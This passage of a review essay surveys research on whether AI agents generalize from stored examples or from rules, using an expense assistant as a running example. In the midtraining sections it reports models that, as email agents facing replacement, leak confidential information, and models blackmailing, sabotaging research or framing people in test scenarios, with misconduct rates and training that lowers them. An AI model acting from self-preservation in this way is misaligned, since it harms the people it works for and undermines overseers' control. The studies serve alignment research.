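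Dreczkowski and colleagues call the behaviour of such methods predictable because the robot always follows a motion that somebody demonstrated. They expect, but did not test, that a robot replaying a demonstration would ignore an obstacle in its way and probably hit it. In that case, someone who had watched the demonstration could accurately predict a motion they would not want the robot to make.

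### Mixing copying with a learned policy

An agent can copy when a situation is familiar and rely on its training when it is not. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, built an agent that does this in video games and simulated robot tasks. At each step it retrieves the 19 most similar recorded situations and puts them in the input of a trained network. It then combines the network's choice with the action from the closest record:

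action = e^(−10d) · (copied action) + (1 − e^(−10d)) · (network's action)

Here d is the distance to the closest record, on a scale from 0 to 1. The copied action gets 82% of the weight at a distance of 0.02, 37% at 0.1, and 5% at 0.3. In games where the agent chooses between buttons, the formula mixes probabilities.

Copying the action from the closest record, without a trained policy, matched or beat large general-purpose agents in environments that were new to them. REGENT consistently improved on plain copying. When the researchers removed the copied action from the formula, REGENT did no better than chance in new environments, even though its input still included the 19 records. Relevant examples alone were not enough for this network, just as Lampinen's small networks had to learn how to use retrieved text.

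Sridhar and colleagues also proved a limit on how far REGENT can fall short of the expert that provided its records. In a task of H steps worth at most one point each, the expected shortfall is no more than the smaller of H and

H² · (1 − e^(−10d*))

where d* is the distance from the most isolated possible situation to its closest record. The H² reflects the way errors accumulate, since one wrong step can spoil all the steps after it. The limit shrinks as more demonstrations fill the gaps, but it is very loose. For a task of 100 steps, it tells an observer something useful only if every possible situation lies within about 0.001 of a record. Otherwise it allows the agent to lose all 100 points.

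Newer work has used retrieval to let a robot do tasks outside its training. The robot in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) had been trained only to open a cabinet. Without retrieval, it repeated the cabinet-opening motion whatever the task, and succeeded in 10% of trials at placing a bottle and 0% at closing the cabinet. With access to recordings of human hands doing these tasks, it succeeded in 80% of trials at placing the bottle and 30% at closing the cabinet, with its policy's weights unchanged. Each figure comes from only ten trials.

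### Language-model agents that follow their records

A language-model agent can keep a memory of past tasks and what it did in each. For each new task, it retrieves the most similar records and adds them to its input as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, another plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and the third identifies attacks on a network.

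All three agents showed what the study calls *experience-following*. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. For the hospital agent, the researchers measured output similarity with a tool for detecting plagiarized code. Tests of the driving agent with two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, showed the same pattern. However, the published curves plot running averages of task similarity and output similarity over the whole sequence of tasks. Both averages tend to rise as the memory fills up, which can make the link look tighter than it is for individual tasks. Some records also matched a new task well without leading to a similar output.

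Following past records helps only if the records are good. The researchers compared several policies for what to store, starting each agent with 100 or 180 records. Under the strictest policy, an agent kept only the attempts that were close enough to the known correct answer, a check that stood in for human review. The figures are success rates.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
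|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with later removal of records that led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing none, although it left the hospital agent with 2,411 records instead of 100. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to *error propagation*, in which the agent retrieves a faulty record, makes a similar mistake and stores the result, which misleads it on later tasks. To test this, they reran the driving agent with the same retrieved situations but replaced its stored paths with correct ones. The corrected version did better, and its lead grew over time when the agent stored every attempt. With the strict check, the lead shrank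 and eventually disappeared.

Removing bad records also requires an accurate way to identify them. When a language model decided which records had led to poor results, deleting them lowered the network agent's success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%.

An expense assistant could start the same loop by carelessly approving one expense. If it stores that approval alongside the manager's decisions, it may later treat the approval as a precedent. Labelling each record with who made the decision would let the assistant give priority to the manager's decisions.

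### Stored records against stored lessons

Instead of whole records, an agent can keep lessons drawn from them, such as rules, summaries and descriptions of useful skills. Lessons are shorter, and one lesson can cover many tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared four designs:

- *Trajectory memory* keeps a record of each attempt, with every action, observation and result.
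- *Abstraction memory* keeps the lessons the agent has drawn from its attempts.
- *Joint memory* keeps both.
- *Anti-persistence* keeps the records, writes guidance for each new task when that seems useful, and discards the guidance afterwards.

The researchers tested these designs with three language models on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and tested it on tasks it had not practised. The table shows the percentage of those tasks each agent completed, averaged over three runs.

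| Model and benchmark | Records | Lessons | Both | Fresh guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
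| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Agents using stored records scored higher than agents using stored lessons in seven of the nine comparisons, and lessons led in the other two by about one point or less. An agent without any memory averaged about 41%, so even lessons helped on average. Adding lessons to the records usually lowered scores, most severely for Llama on ScienceWorld. The exception was Gemma, which did better on WebShop and ScienceWorld with both than with records alone.

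Guidance written fresh for each task had the highest average. The agent first looks up how well different ways of using its records worked on similar tasks. It may then use the records directly, extract patterns of action from successful attempts, write a general plan, or list mistakes to avoid. Wang and colleagues illustrate the last option with a constructed example of heating an egg and putting it on the table. A similar attempt had failed because the agent tried to heat a tomato it had not picked up, so the guidance includes the rule that the agent must be holding an object before heating it.

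This design combines the two ways of generalizing. The agent consults records of past cases that resemble the new task, then usually acts on a summary of them. Because it writes the summary after seeing the task, it can include only what is relevant, whereas an agent writing a lesson months earlier has to predict what will be relevant.

The fresh-guidance agents also had a method for choosing how to use their records, so the table does not isolate the effect of discarding the guidance. In a separate test that comes closer to isolating it, the researchers let some agents store the same kind of guidance for later tasks, and success fell in all four settings they tried. On ALFWorld, it fell from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama and from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen.

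### When written lessons help

These results are not evidence against written lessons in general. Fresh guidance often consists of written lessons, and agents that could use it beat agents with only the raw records in all nine comparisons. Performance seems to depend on whether the lesson is correct and suits the task.

Wang and colleagues directly tested whether the correctness of skills affects an agent's performance. The language model GPT-5.5 first wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. In each pair, one skill contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. Qwen completed 23% of 30 tasks without any skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The drop from 23% to 20% amounts to about one task, but the improvement from correct skills is larger. Because GPT-5.5 wrote the skills, Qwen did not have to work out the lessons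 from its own attempts.

Qwen's success on WebShop with abstraction memory also rose, from 38.7% to 46.0%, when GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before it was stored. But adding the approved lessons to the fresh-guidance agent as a permanent store lowered that agent's success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

For the expense assistant, this suggests keeping the manager's decisions and summarizing the relevant ones when a claim arrives. This doesn't apply to rules she has written herself, because the assistant doesn't have to guess them from examples.

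### How a deleted rule can return

Deleting a faulty lesson may not remove the error. Suppose the assistant wrongly concludes from the record that sales claims don't need receipts. It approves 20 sales claims without receipts and stores the approvals. The manager then deletes the rule. The next time the assistant summarizes its records, it finds those 20 approvals and writes the same rule again.

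Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*. In error propagation, the agent reuses a faulty record or rule that is still in its memory. In error reproduction, the original rule may be gone, but the actions it caused lead the agent to infer a new one. They break the probability of this happening in a single round of summarizing into three parts:

probability of a new faulty rule entering memory by this route = q · α · η

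The probability that the records the agent summarizes include one made while a faulty rule was in its input is q. The probability that the agent then writes a faulty rule is α, and the probability that this rule gets into permanent memory is η. If the three are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.1. Excluding the affected records reduces q to zero, and rejecting every faulty rule reduces η to zero, but deleting the old rule alone does not reduce either to zero.

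Some evidence suggests that faults in stored lessons carry over to new lessons derived from them. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as faulty if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points for Llama on ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues accept that these figures do not establish a cause. An agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly for difficult tasks, which would make both the old lesson and the new one look faulty.

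Discarding guidance after use doesn't fully solve the problem either. Bad guidance can still lead to bad actions, which stay in the records and can mislead the next summary.

Storing separate records can even make an error last longer. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, inserted a false statement into simulated conversations with a language model and followed it for 12 more turns. The error stayed in memory when the system kept each exchange as a separate entry, but gradually disappeared when the system kept rewriting a single summary. With the summary, the error's effect on the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 58 percentage points on the next turn to 4 on the twelfth.

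These were conversations rather than tasks carried out by agents, so they don't contradict the finding that records work better than lessons. They do show that whether an error survives depends on how a system updates its memory as well as on what it stores. Letting errors fade is also a poor substitute for correcting them, because a summary that gradually loses a false statement may also lose a true one, such as the manager's approval of the trade-fair stand.

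Xiao and colleagues also compared ways to repair the damage when the summary had been rewritten. Restoring the correct memory reduced the remaining error by 70.2%, restoring only the recent conversation reduced it by 27.5%, and doing both reduced it by 98.3%. If the manager corrects a rule mid-conversation, the assistant therefore also needs to set aside earlier messages that relied on the old version.

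### Whose behaviour the agents learned from

The cabinet-opening, cup-grasping and thousand-task robots learned from human demonstrations, as did the robot that used recordings of human hands. REGENT's demonstrations came from expert programs. The agents that Xiong and colleagues studied started with correct records, or for the network agent, records written by GPT-4o, and then added their own attempts. Wang's agents learned only from their own attempts. An agent that stored only a person's decisions would not reuse its own errors as examples, but it would still copy that person's mistakes.

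These experiments counted opened doors, correct answers and completed purchases, and none measured value-faithfulness. Someone may open a cabinet slowly because there are glasses inside. A robot that learned from them to open the door, but not to take the same care, could pull it open roughly and get the same score for success.

The measure of success can also affect what an agent learns next. In Xiong's best-performing design, a record stays in memory only if it keeps leading to good results, and Wang's fresh-guidance agents choose how to use their records based on what has worked before. For an expense assistant, the easiest measure of success might be that nobody complained about a decision. The sales team won't complain when the assistant approves a claim without a receipt, and the auditor may not see it for months. Until then, the assistant would count each approval as a success and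 keep it as an example for later claims.

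## Tests of whether a model learns the value behind the examples

To find out whether the expense assistant has learned to check for receipts or to favour the sales team, a tester needs claims on which those two rules give different answers. Some researchers have built such tests for human values. Others have tried to keep models from learning the wrong rule by teaching them the reasons behind the examples as well as the examples.

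### Values tied to surface features

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, even if it means a longer wait. By coincidence, all these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned what the patient cares about would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned to choose by specialty would recommend only family doctors, including those who explain very little.

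The benchmark turns this situation into thousands of questions, each pairing values with surface features. The values include duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as not harming others, and social values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, such as tradition. The surface features are matters of taste, such as whether an AI system addresses people formally.

A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers the same combination of features. For example, the user may prefer software that avoids harm and adapts to its users over software that corrects past errors and never changes its methods. The test then swaps one feature between the two options, and the model has to predict whether this user would choose *unchanging* software that avoids harm or *adaptive* software that corrects errors.

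The score is the share of predictions that follow the value. Nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, averaged 0.30, and all of them scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The average was 0.31 with five examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40. Instructing the models to generalize the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because their written reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. The benchmark's data are public, but no results for newer models seem to have appeared, so these figures may not describe current systems.

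Ashkinaze and colleagues also had people check the questions. Participants who knew which value a user held picked the option that fitted it in 91% of 200 trials. In another check, participants knew which value and feature each option was meant to express, and matched the descriptions to the options 98% of the time. The options therefore express the intended values. But these checks don't show how well people would do the models' task, because the participants didn't have to infer the user's value from past choices.

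The models also did well on these checks. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models have much more trouble working out which value explains a set of choices than recognizing a value once they know what to look for.

They note that a perfect link between a value and a surface feature is an artificial worst case. They add that values are harder to see than surface features and do not always guide choices, so predicting the value-aligned option is not always reasonable. They therefore think differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. They tested only learning from examples in the prompt, so a model trained on such choices might behave differently.

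### What the score measures

The benchmark is a cue-conflict test, so it measures feature bias. On Dasgupta and colleagues' scale, a score of 0.30 is a bias of −0.20, in favour of the surface feature. This score does not show whether the models generalized from exemplars or from a rule.

Two very different learners could score 0.30. In 70% of trials, a rule learner might conclude that the user likes adaptive software, and in the other 30% that the user wants to avoid harm. An exemplar learner like the GCM could get the same score by giving the surface feature more attention than the value. If a difference in the feature multiplies similarity by 0.3 and a difference in value multiplies it by 0.7, then unchanging software that avoids harm has a similarity of 0.3 to the options the user chose and 0.7 to those the user rejected. The exemplar learner therefore picks it 30% of the time.

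More examples would not help either learner. Going from five choices to 40 multiplies both of the exemplar learner's similarity totals by eight, so their ratio stays the same. A rule learner still can't decide between the two rules, because each new choice fits both. The design should therefore produce nearly identical scores for 5, 20 and 40 examples, as it did, and these scores are not evidence that the models learn poorly from examples.

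A partial-exposure version could distinguish the two learners. Suppose that in the record, the user accepted adaptive software that avoids harm and rejected error-correcting software, both adaptive and unchanging. The model must predict whether the user would accept unchanging software that avoids harm. A rule learner that recognizes the values predicts acceptance, because adaptiveness made no difference in the record. If the record contains equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, the exemplar learner described above predicts acceptance only 40% of the time.

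The tester would also need a zero-shot condition, in which the record includes only adaptive software and the same exemplar learner answers yes 59% of the time. Its accuracy thus falls by 19 percentage points when rejections consistent with the user's value are added to the record, while a rule learner's accuracy stays the same.

The benchmark offers a choice between two pieces of software, but it would be better to ask about one at a time. If the alternative were adaptive software that corrects errors, a model could answer correctly just by avoiding something the user had already rejected.

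### Reasons learned before the examples

When the examples leave the answer open, the result depends on preferences the model already has. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of where these preferences come from. It uses a mathematical model of politeness, originally developed for people, in which a speaker balances being informative, being kind and being seen to care about both. For example, a speaker who thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five might call it "not amazing".

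Murthy and colleagues fitted this model to the answers language models gave during further training. They combined two starting models, two sets of feedback on what makes a good answer and two training methods. The starting model appeared to influence the final balance more than the choice of feedback or method. This is weak evidence, since the study covered only two starting models and one kind of situation, but it suggests that the effect of examples may depend on a model's background.

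Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately influence that background in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Some AI developers write a specification of how a model should behave, then train the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. Before this training on conversations, Li and colleagues train the model on generated documents that discuss the specification and the reasons for it.

The first test used preferences about cheese. The demonstrations expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, which could reflect a taste for affordable things, American things or just certain cheeses. One copy of Llama 3.1-8B trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another trained on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first model tended to prefer cheaper options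 in areas such as art and transport, and the second tended to endorse pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents and then the conversations had a stronger effect than training on the documents alone.

This directly demonstrates that one set of examples can lead to different values. For the expense assistant, the equivalent would be a note from the manager explaining that she has to account for the money to an auditor. The six original decisions would then indicate a concern for receipts rather than for the sales team.

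The effect was less consistent when other researchers repeated the experiment on six models (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*). They wanted to test whether the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese conversations. Because documents about American values could make a model more pro-American on their own, they compared the documents' effect with and without the cheese training. If the documents raised pro-American answers by 20 points in models without cheese training and by 30 points in models with it, the 10-point difference would be the part of the effect that depended on the cheese training.

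Baines and colleagues measured 12 differences (six models and two values), of which six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could not be distinguished from zero. Llama showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. Three models were more pro-American after the documents alone than after documents and cheese together. Baines and colleagues did not have all the original data or scoring code, and they trained each model only once, so some of the inconsistency may come from their reconstruction. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that a written reason will determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

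### From cheese to misconduct

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. They tested models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and could prevent it by doing harm, such as leaking confidential information. The demonstrations were short conversations that did not present this choice. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify harmful means.

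The table shows how often two models took a harmful action. In the second and third rows, the demonstrations included the model's reasoning. Baines and colleagues also tested the released models, and these results appear as "retested".

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 67.4% | 54% | 50.9% |
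| Demonstrations only | 48% | 47.9% | 14% | 14.0% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 3.3% | 7% | 10.7% |

Li and colleagues say that neither stage alone came close to the combined result. Demonstrations alone clearly fell well short for Qwen2.5, but they produced most of the reduction in Qwen3's rate. In the retest, adding the documents lowered Qwen3's rate by only about three percentage points.

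The documents were especially useful when demonstrations were scarce. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about one fortieth as many demonstrations to reach a similar rate of misconduct. This comparison excludes the 41 million tokens of documents, but a developer can generate documents from a specification, whereas good demonstrations may be harder to obtain. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 demonstrations with reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both versions then had almost no misconduct, so the test could no longer show whether one was better.

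The email test differed from the demonstrations in its setting, but its subject was close to that of the documents. The specification covered self-preservation, and the test involved an AI agent facing replacement. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a stated principle in a new setting. It is weaker evidence that the model could handle a conflict the specification did not discuss.

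### Bare rules, more rules or explanations

A developer who wants to improve a short list of rules can explain the reasons for the rules or add more detailed ones. Li and colleagues compared these approaches by writing three specifications with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another added the values and motives behind them, and the third divided the rules into many subrules. The two longer specifications had the same length, and the amount of training was the same for all three.

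Both explanations and subrules reduced misconduct compared with bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage against one error, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this error was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

An explanation can help with cases that a rule's writer did not foresee. If the manager's rule is "every claim needs a receipt", a subrule could allow a bank statement for a parking meter. The explanation "I have to show the auditor where the money went" covers the parking meter and other claims that have no subrule. But a subrule is easier to check, and a model can interpret a broad reason too loosely. For example, an assistant might decide that an email from the sales team is enough for the auditor. Li and colleagues' results are a good argument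 for giving reasons, but they do not show that reasons can replace detailed rules, because adding subrules also helped.

### Reasons given with the examples

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, included the reasons for the behaviour in the demonstrations. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios designed to tempt it. Without further training, the average rate was 22%.

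Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which an AI system never gave in to temptation. This lowered the rate at which the model gave in only to 15%. They then generated new responses under instructions that encouraged qualities such as honesty and respect for human decisions, and removed those instructions before training. The AI system in these examples still resisted temptation, but more often discussed its ethical reasons. Training on the best version of these examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and increasing the training set from about 30 million to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

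This comes close to isolating the effect of reasons, because the scenarios were similar and the AI system resisted in all of them. But the new instructions also encouraged it to act differently, for instance by openly objecting to an unfair rule, so some of the improvement may come from these better actions.

Kutasov and colleagues then built a training set much less like the test. In these conversations, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI system gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice produced the same improvement as training on the 85 million tokens of tempting scenarios. The model trained on advice also had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment, while training on the tempting scenarios did little to improve behaviour outside them.

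The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, only slightly below the untrained model's 22%. So training examples that look different from the test are not enough to produce good generalization. The rewriting may have improved both the advice and the reasons for it, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

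The poor results outside the tempting scenarios resemble those of a learner that depends on similarity to its examples. But they could also come from a narrow rule such as "do not blackmail anyone to avoid being shut down". Kutasov and colleagues did not test which explanation is correct.

This study and Li and colleagues' study both come from Anthropic, which developed Claude and the midtraining method, and three researchers worked on both. Their agreement is weaker support than two independent results would be. Kutasov and colleagues say that other developers may get different results, and that their own tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests did not cover.

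The manager could add a short reason to each decision in the expense record, such as "queried because I couldn't show this to the auditor". That would take much less of her time than making enough decisions to distinguish the effect of the receipt from that of the sales team. But people do not always know why they decided something, as Allen found, so a tester should check the manager's stated reasons against her decisions.

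### When demonstrations contradict the reasons

A person's record may contain mistakes or decisions made by someone else. Baines and colleagues tested how well models retain reasons learned from documents despite such examples. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter based on factors such as whether a crew is skilled enough and how many voyages it has already had that year. Another set described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew.

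The models then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. Baines and colleagues later tested them on cases where the charter favoured a more expensive crew. The largest model followed whichever motive its documents had described, choosing the charter's crew 90% of the time after the charter documents and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the price documents.

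Baines and colleagues next replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that supported the opposite motive. The model trained on the charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the model trained on the other documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. These 164 examples largely undid the effect of the documents, which contained 190 million tokens.

Baines and colleagues describe this as a weakness of midtraining, but a good rule learner might do the same. After the change, "choose the cheapest crew" fitted all 8,192 demonstrations, while the charter fitted only 8,028. Those 8,028 fitted both rules, so they could not help decide between them. The remaining 164 fitted only "choose the cheapest crew", so a learner that trusts every demonstration should abandon the charter.

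Not all real demonstrations deserve such trust. A few sales claims that the manager's deputy approved without receipts might outweigh her written explanation, even though hundreds of other decisions fit it. Asking the assistant about its principles would not be a sufficient check, because the model in the experiment still endorsed the charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following it.

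In the email test, the documents gave some protection against contrary demonstrations. When 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5's misconduct rate was 31% with the documents and 65% without them. When 20% did, the rate with the documents was 67%, about the same as for a model given neither stage of training.

### Principles that nobody demonstrated

Baines and colleagues tested whether reasons help a model apply principles that never came up in the demonstrations. They demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses and included the other two only in the documents. The documents raised the largest model's success on those two clauses from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. Both models fully learned the five demonstrated clauses even without the documents.

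The documents included worked examples of the two missing clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with general descriptions, the improvement shrank. The models therefore still depended partly on examples, but on ones in the documents rather than in the demonstrations. An expense assistant may similarly need to see an explanation applied to a few claims before it can use the explanation reliably.

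Demonstrations can even make a model less likely to use an undemonstrated rule. In another experiment, models were given text about an invented programming language and then trained on programs that used only some of its rules. The largest model's use of the remaining rules fell from about 75% to 50% during this training.

The kind of later training also matters. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that training a model on stories and articles about AI systems behaving badly made it choose worse actions in similar multiple-choice scenarios. After further training on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, the effect mostly disappeared in realistic tests of conversation and tool use. In those tests, the model trained on documents about good behaviour did no better than the one trained on documents about bad behaviour.

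Kutasov and colleagues found a more lasting effect. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, and the resulting improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers and included no safety training. OpenAI's documents also depicted fictional AI systems without teaching a specification. These differences could explain the conflicting results, though neither study varied them one at a time.

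### Past cases instead of written principles

People can agree about particular cases without agreeing on a principle that explains them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses a proposal to align AI systems through such agreements, much as courts use precedents. A group would decide a set of detailed cases, and an AI system would generalize from them. Supporters hope it would accommodate more points of view than a list of principles written by a company. Its proposers had not yet used it to train a language model.

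Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained models on reasoning that used cases, though the cases illustrated broad safety principles rather than recording a community's decisions. They give the example of a teacher who wants students to attack a simple website built for a security class. A model with the rule "refuse all requests for cyberattacks" would refuse the teacher, but a set of cases could show it that the target and the risk of reuse also matter.

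Jin and colleagues compared detailed safety rules with a short principle accompanied by cases. Small open models trained to reason from the principle and cases gave fewer harmful answers and refused unnecessarily less often than those trained to reason from the rules. Adding a reward for refusing harmful requests with an explanation made the models safer still. One model also answered 91.2% of safe requests that sounded dangerous, up from 88.8% before training.

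In this comparison, the version with cases also had much shorter rules. A long list of rules may have encouraged the models to look for forbidden topics, so shortening it could have helped even without cases. To separate the effects, researchers would need to test the short rules without cases and the long rules with them. The trained models also did not look up cases when they answered, so the results do not show that they generalized from exemplars.

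Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a method that does consult individual cases. They used two tasks. In one, people or language models decided whether to keep or remove comments in three communities on the discussion site Reddit. In the other, they rated how toxic social media posts would seem to two groups of people with different experiences of online abuse. For each new item, the method works as follows:

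1. It retrieves the 15 past cases whose wording is closest in meaning.
2. A person or a language model decides which of these are relevant precedents.
3. It derives the new decision from the decisions in those precedents.

Chen and Zhang compared this with giving people or models the written guidelines for each task. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the group had decided. In four of the five groups, precedents improved people's accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points and the language models' accuracy by 20.8 to 32.9 points. In the fifth, a Reddit community where people ask whether they have behaved badly, neither improvement was statistically significant.

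In the four successful groups, precedents helped only when they were *binding*, meaning that people's final decisions had to follow from the cases they had selected. When people saw the same cases but could decide freely, they did no better than people with the guidelines. Apparently they could recognize relevant precedents but did not always follow them. In the fifth group, cases helped significantly only when people could decide freely.

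These are large improvements, but they do not show that cases are better than every possible summary. The precedents came from the same record of decisions as the correct answers, while the guidelines may have described the communities' practice poorly. A fairer comparison would include a summary of the same past decisions. The language models also had an advantage with cases, since they examined each of the 15 cases separately but made only one judgement from the guidelines.

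A system can also agree with past decisions without being faithful to the values behind them. If a community's moderators have been unintentionally harsher towards newcomers, a system that follows their precedents will be accurate but repeat the bias. Someone could at least look for the cause in the list of selected precedents.

If the expense assistant used this method for the hall, it would have to decide whether the trade-fair stand is a relevant precedent. It could do that much more reliably if the record included the manager's reason for approving the stand.

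## Tests of how well new behaviour can be foreseen and traced

The manager can try to guess what the expense assistant will do with next month's claims before she lets it decide alone. Before release, its developer can look for a measurement that predicts its decisions. If the assistant later approves a claim it should have queried, an auditor can ask which past decisions led to the approval. An assistant may do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, if an assistant compares each claim with thousands of records, its decisions may be hard to predict but fairly easy to trace afterwards if it logs the records it used.

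### What people expect after seeing a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge a language model's abilities from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

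For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. A small language model trained on the judgements could partly predict when they did. Given one pair that led people to revise and one that didn't, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then used this small model to estimate what people would expect of eight language models, and compared those expectations with the models' actual answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, the expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1, while the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.466. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

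The reversal is too small to support a confident ranking of the models. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong. People would therefore have given each model a roughly 60% chance of being right on the questions it failed. More importantly, people were poor at foreseeing the errors of any of the models, weak or strong.

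One reason may be that people think an AI system has a single general ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people also expect AI to struggle with whatever humans find hard. In a test with 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how difficult people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that were harder for people, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers.

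Experience did not reliably correct this expectation. In another experiment, 117 participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI system, and saw the result each time. The AI system was better only at problems that were hard for people. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI system for every problem when it had a name and typed out its answers like a person, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a "black box".

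People may cope better when the errors follow a simple pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that made mistakes on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams in a set. The participants then bid for the chance to use it, and they bid less after seeing more mistakes. Mistakes on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than mistakes on complex ones (average bids were 23 and 25 cents). Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a tool whose strengths differ from a person's, as they do with calculators, if they can see clearly what it is good at.

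These experiments mostly concern whether an answer will be right, but the manager also needs to know which of several defensible decisions the assistant will make. None of the experiments compared an agent that uses examples with one that uses a rule. They do suggest that seeing the assistant handle twenty taxi fares correctly could make the manager too confident about how it will handle the hall.

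### Asking the agent

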